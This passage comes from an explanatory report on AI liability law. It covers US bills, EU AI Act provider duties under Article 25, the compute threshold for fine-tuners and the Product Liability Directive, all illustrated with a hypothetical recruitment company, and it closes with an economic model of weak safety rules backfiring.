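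In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed the broader SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, November 2026) describes it as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier AI, with incident reporting and civil penalties.

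According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For example, if a model renewing prescriptions sent one patient's records to a stranger, the developer might have to pay even if Doctronic had removed the employee who would have caught the mistake.

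The developer's liability would depend largely on whose intentions counted. If an action counted as unintended whenever the developer had not planned for it, a partner could create new liability for the developer by finding a new use. Developers would then have a strong reason to ask partners what they were doing, and perhaps to ban medical uses altogether. If the partner's intentions counted, the developer would be liable for a model that failed to follow instructions, but perhaps not for one that did exactly what a reckless partner wanted.

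The meaning of "third party" would matter too. A driver hit by a patient who fell asleep after a mistaken renewal would seem to qualify. Sewell was a user of Character.AI, so a rule limited to third parties might not have helped his mother.

The SAFE AI Act was not law in early December 2026. Maloy was its only Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues noted that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

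## European law on a model that a partner has adapted

The European Union has legislated on several questions that American courts and lawmakers are still arguing about. Its AI Act of 2024 sets out what each company in the supply chain must do when an AI system goes on sale. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, determines who pays when defective software injures someone.

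A hypothetical case shows how the two laws work. A developer sells a writing assistant that runs on its general-purpose model, and a recruitment company uses it to draft letters to job applicants. A year later, the company starts using the same software to score and rank applicants, and to reject the lowest-scoring third without anyone reading their applications.

### Who becomes the provider

The AI Act places most of the duties for a system on its provider, normally the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. These duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* notes. Software that decides which applicants to reject is therefore high-risk, though software that only words the rejection letters normally would not be. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works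 and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling it, the provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 25 deals with companies that change a system after someone else has put it on the market. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

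- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk.

Because the recruitment company has changed the purpose, it takes on the provider's duties for the ranking system, and the developer stops being that system's provider. This would be true even if the company had not altered the model.

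The result would be much the same if the company had bought only API access and written the ranking software itself. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) treats a company that builds someone else's model into a system as the likely provider of that system. The developer remains the provider of the model and has separate duties in that role.

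*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can have several of these roles. The recruitment company would be a fine-tuner, an integrator and a deployer if it trained the model on old applications, built the ranking software and used it to choose its own staff.

A client can also become the provider if it substantially modifies the system. Suppose the recruitment company sells a version that only suggests a shortlist for an employee to check, and a supermarket chain switches the check off. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. High-risk systems must allow human oversight, so switching off the check would probably qualify. But if the recruitment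 company had planned and assessed the change in advance, as Doctronic and Utah planned the gradual withdrawal of doctors' checks, it would probably remain the provider.

### What help the developer owes

The recruitment company can't easily assess a system whose main part came from someone else, so Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. The EU's 2026 amendments spell out this duty. Where relevant, the original provider has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

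If the developer knew that its model often misread dates of employment, for example, it would have to tell the recruitment company. The company could also ask for access to test 10,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The developer can still protect its trade secrets, so it might refuse to hand over its training data.

The developer can avoid this duty to cooperate and hand over the documentation by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exemption is fair to a developer that never wanted its writing assistant used to judge people, and it lets the developer decide which markets to serve.

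But a developer can write such a ban in one sentence, and Article 25 does not require it to check whether customers obey. A recruitment company that ignored the ban would still become the provider, but would have no right to the information it needed to fill that role well. Job applicants would benefit if the lack of documents led the company to give up its plan, but would be worse off if it went ahead anyway. A regulator might doubt that the developer had "clearly specified" a ban if the developer's own sales staff were helping the customer to break it.

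The exclusion also removes one way for the developer to learn about new uses. Article 25 doesn't require the partner to report a change of purpose to the developer, but a partner that needs documents for its conformity assessment has to ask for them, which reveals the new use. A partner that knows the developer has forbidden the use has good reason not to reveal it.

Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. It makes no exception for suppliers that have banned high-risk use, although such a supplier would probably not want to sign. It exempts free, open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so a company that publishes its model's weights may still need agreements with recruiters it doesn't know.

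CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. In the invented case, a cloud company might resell the model to a software firm, which might sell a ranking tool to the recruitment company. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model contracts, which small companies could use instead of negotiating each agreement from scratch.

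### What model providers must do anyway

The developer has other duties simply because it supplies a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must give documentation to companies that build on the model, covering the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its inputs and outputs, what they need to integrate it, and what kind of data went into it. The developer must provide this without being asked and keep it up to date, even if it bans high-risk use under Article 25.

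The recruitment company would learn something about the model's general limits from these documents, but perhaps nothing about how the model ranks applicants. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from providing the documents, unless the model is among the most capable.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in that top group, which it calls models with systemic risk, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers to public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example. The developer of such a model must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against theft. It must also reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from how people use the model,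 and it must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

One recruitment company's unfair rankings would seldom be a systemic risk. If 500 companies used the same model and it underrated the same group of people every time, those people might be unable to find work anywhere, which would be much closer to a systemic risk. The developer would have trouble noticing, because rejected applicants complain to employers, if they complain at all. The duty to track incidents gives the developer a reason to ask its partners to pass on such complaints, but it doesn't remove the privacy limits on reading the partners' traffic.

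### Which duties apply now

According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
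| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

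AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the December 2027 date for the listed uses. EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widened the AI Office's enforcement powers.

In December 2026, therefore, the Commission can already fine the developer for failing to document its model, while the recruitment company has another year before it must meet the obligations of a provider of a high-risk system. Applicants have some protection in the meantime, because EU data protection law restricts important decisions about people that are fully automated.

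### The one-third guideline

Suppose the recruitment company also trains the model further on its old job applications. The AI Act does not specify when such a change makes the company the provider of a new model. The European Commission decided that the company should become one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if the further training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

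If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original model, the threshold is 10²⁵. Suppose the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The computing needed to train a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the company would reach the threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens. A million applications of 2,000 tokens each contain only 2 billion tokens, and training on them once would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the threshold. The company would need about 1.7 billion applications to reach it, nearly four for every person in the EU.

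If a partner doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A partner that added 5 × 10²⁴ operations to the model in this example would be at half the real threshold but above the substitute. A developer that keeps its figures secret could therefore make a partner responsible for a model even though the partner is below the real threshold.

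The Commission adopted the guideline because it expects training on this scale to change a model noticeably and use a great deal of new data, and because it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how that training will affect systemic risk. It made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently.

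A partner that crosses the threshold only has to document its changes and new data, not the whole model. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one is too. The partner must then notify the Commission and take on the testing, security and incident duties.

The guideline protects small companies from rules they could never afford to follow. As a measure of danger it is poor, because experimenters have weakened a model's safety training with modest amounts of fine-tuning. The recruitment company can also let its software reject people unaided without using any training at all. Article 25 covers that change, since it looks at the purpose:

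| What the recruitment company does | Provider of a model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters with the original model | No | No |
| Ranks applicants with the original model | No | Yes |
| Trains the model on a million applications, then ranks people with it | No | Yes |
| Adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of training, but only drafts letters | Probably | No |

A change could make a model more dangerous yet meet neither test, if it used little computing and served no listed high-risk purpose. The Commission accepts that few modifications now use a third of the original model's training compute, and it may change its approach as companies spend more on further training. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

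### Which injuries the new liability rules cover

The AI Act doesn't entitle applicants to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, entitles people to compensation for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December.

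Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law. As of August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

Most rejected applicants will get nothing from the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but not missing out on a job. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejected 60 times could claim if this caused depression that a doctor recognised, and could then also recover resulting losses, such as the cost of treatment. Otherwise the applicant would have to use national law, for example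 on discrimination.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a renewed European approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that by October 2026 lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member told the critics, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The existing Directive already covers that kind of harm, so unfair rejections, which it does not cover, are a better argument for new rules.

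### When the developer has to pay

Suppose the recruitment company built its ranking software on the developer's API, and the depressed applicant sues. The Directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* points out that the Directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The recruitment company is the manufacturer of the ranking software, and the developer's model is a component, a term that includes digital services a product can't work without.

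A component maker is liable if its part is defective and makes the whole product defective. The applicant can then claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. The recruitment company's own mistakes don't reduce the developer's liability.

The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the partner's product or in the partner's instructions. So the outcome depends on why the software rejected the applicant:

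| Why the software rejected the applicant | Recruitment company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The company told it to reject anyone with a gap in employment | Liable | Not liable, because the product's design was at fault |
| The model misread the dates and saw a gap that wasn't there | Liable | Probably liable |
| The model read dates correctly until the developer updated it | Liable | Probably liable, including for the update |

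The developer could reply that misreading an occasional date does not make a writing assistant unsafe. A court would consider the instructions that came with the model and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. If the usage policy banned recruitment uses, that would help the developer, but less so if it was common knowledge that employers used such models to sort applications. The developer can't use the ban as a disclaimer, because no contract can limit its liability to an injured person.

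US courts also ask who designed the finished product, under the component-supplier rule that protected DuPont. They have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but the Directive expressly covers software and holds its maker responsible for updates.

### Control after the sale

Under the Directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates, as the developer of a hosted model normally can. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. If the developer knew how to correct the misread dates but didn't, it could not argue that the model had been fine when the recruitment company signed up.

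Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. This rule matters if the recruitment company adapted the finished writing assistant instead of building its own product around the model. The original manufacturer's control also includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification. A modification is substantial if product safety rules say it is. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

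Turning a writing assistant into a tool for judging job applicants would probably qualify. The recruitment company could still defend itself by showing that the defect was in a part its modification had not affected. It might argue this about the misread dates, though the developer would answer that the misreading did no harm until the company began ranking people.

The rule on consent gives developers a reason to be careful about approving new uses. If the developer reviews and approves the recruitment company's plan, the modification may fall within the developer's control, and the developer may remain liable for defects it causes. If the developer refuses and the company goes ahead anyway, the developer can better argue that the change was outside its control. A developer could reasonably approve the ranking system on condition that an employee checks every rejection. If the company later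 removed the employee, it would go beyond what the developer had agreed to.

A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The test is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own failure to look. Ordinary testing with sample applications would have revealed the misread dates. Countries may depart from this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

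An applicant has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is hard without access to the model. Once the applicant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if they fail to. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the applicant shows that they are likely. These presumptions, which the companies can rebut, have much the same aim as Botero Arcila's proposals on the burden of proof.

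Developers of free and open-source software are exempt only if they develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may therefore still be liable for those weights.

### Could rules for partners make developers do less?

After December 2027 the recruitment company will have the most detailed duties concerning its ranking system. This seems sensible because the company knows how it treats applicants, but a developer that expects its partners to find and repair faults may spend less on preventing them. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer compares this to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

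The argument comes from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, an economic model that makes these assumptions:

- The developer chooses first how safe to make its model, and the partner can then add safety but not remove it.
- Each company pays for its own contribution, and the cost rises with the square of that contribution.
- Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.
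- A regulator can set a minimum for the partner's finished product, the developer's model or both, with penalties so strict that nobody breaks the rules.
- Either company can leave the market, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer's level is b₀ and the finished product's level is b₁. The developer's profit is δrb₁ − c₀b₀², and the partner's is (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)², where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs.

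Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. Neither contributes more because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Suppose the law then requires only the partner to ensure that the product reaches 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the partner will contribute the full 0.49 and still make a tiny profit, so the product ends up slightly less safe than without the law.

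| Minimum set by law | Developer adds | Partner adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the finished product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the finished product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the model and 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

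With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A lower minimum has no effect, because the developer would earn less by cutting back. A minimum of 0.60 makes the product safer, but the partner bears nearly all the cost and earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, at least one weak rule for the partner alone will backfire.

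Suitable minimum safety requirements for both companies double the safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would gain if both did more, but without a law neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues also find that rules for the developer alone do not backfire.

Unlike real developers, the developer in the model has no competitors, so the partner can't switch to one whose AI model makes compliance cheaper. In a competitive market, a strict rule for recruiters might lead developers to do more testing to win their business. The partner in the model can also do any safety work the developer leaves out. In practice, as Laufer acknowledges, a company building on an AI model can't easily find the weaknesses it inherits. If the company could not meet the standard without the developer's help, a developer that did nothing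 would lose the customer.

The assumption that safer products earn more is also doubtful for recruitment software, because employers buy it but applicants suffer from its mistakes. If employers would not pay more for fairer rankings, neither company would invest in fairness without a law, and a weak rule could hardly make matters worse.

Laufer says the model is "not a measure of any existing law", and the EU regulates both the developer and the partner. For the next year, the AI Act's duties in the recruitment case fall mainly on the developer, the reverse of the arrangement that backfires. The warning will matter more from December 2027, when the recruitment company will have to make its ranking system safe enough for a high-risk use. The developer may then owe little more than general documentation, especially if it has excluded such uses. The Product Liability Directive gives the developer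 another reason to fix its model where mistakes cause physical injuries, as they could with prescriptions, but much less reason where the usual harm is a lost job.

The EU could reduce this difference by setting modest minimum requirements for developers that allow their models to be used in recruitment. They might have to test whether changing only the name on an application changes the model's score, and give recruiters the results. The recruitment company would still have to test the finished system on its own applicants and decide which rejections an employee must read.
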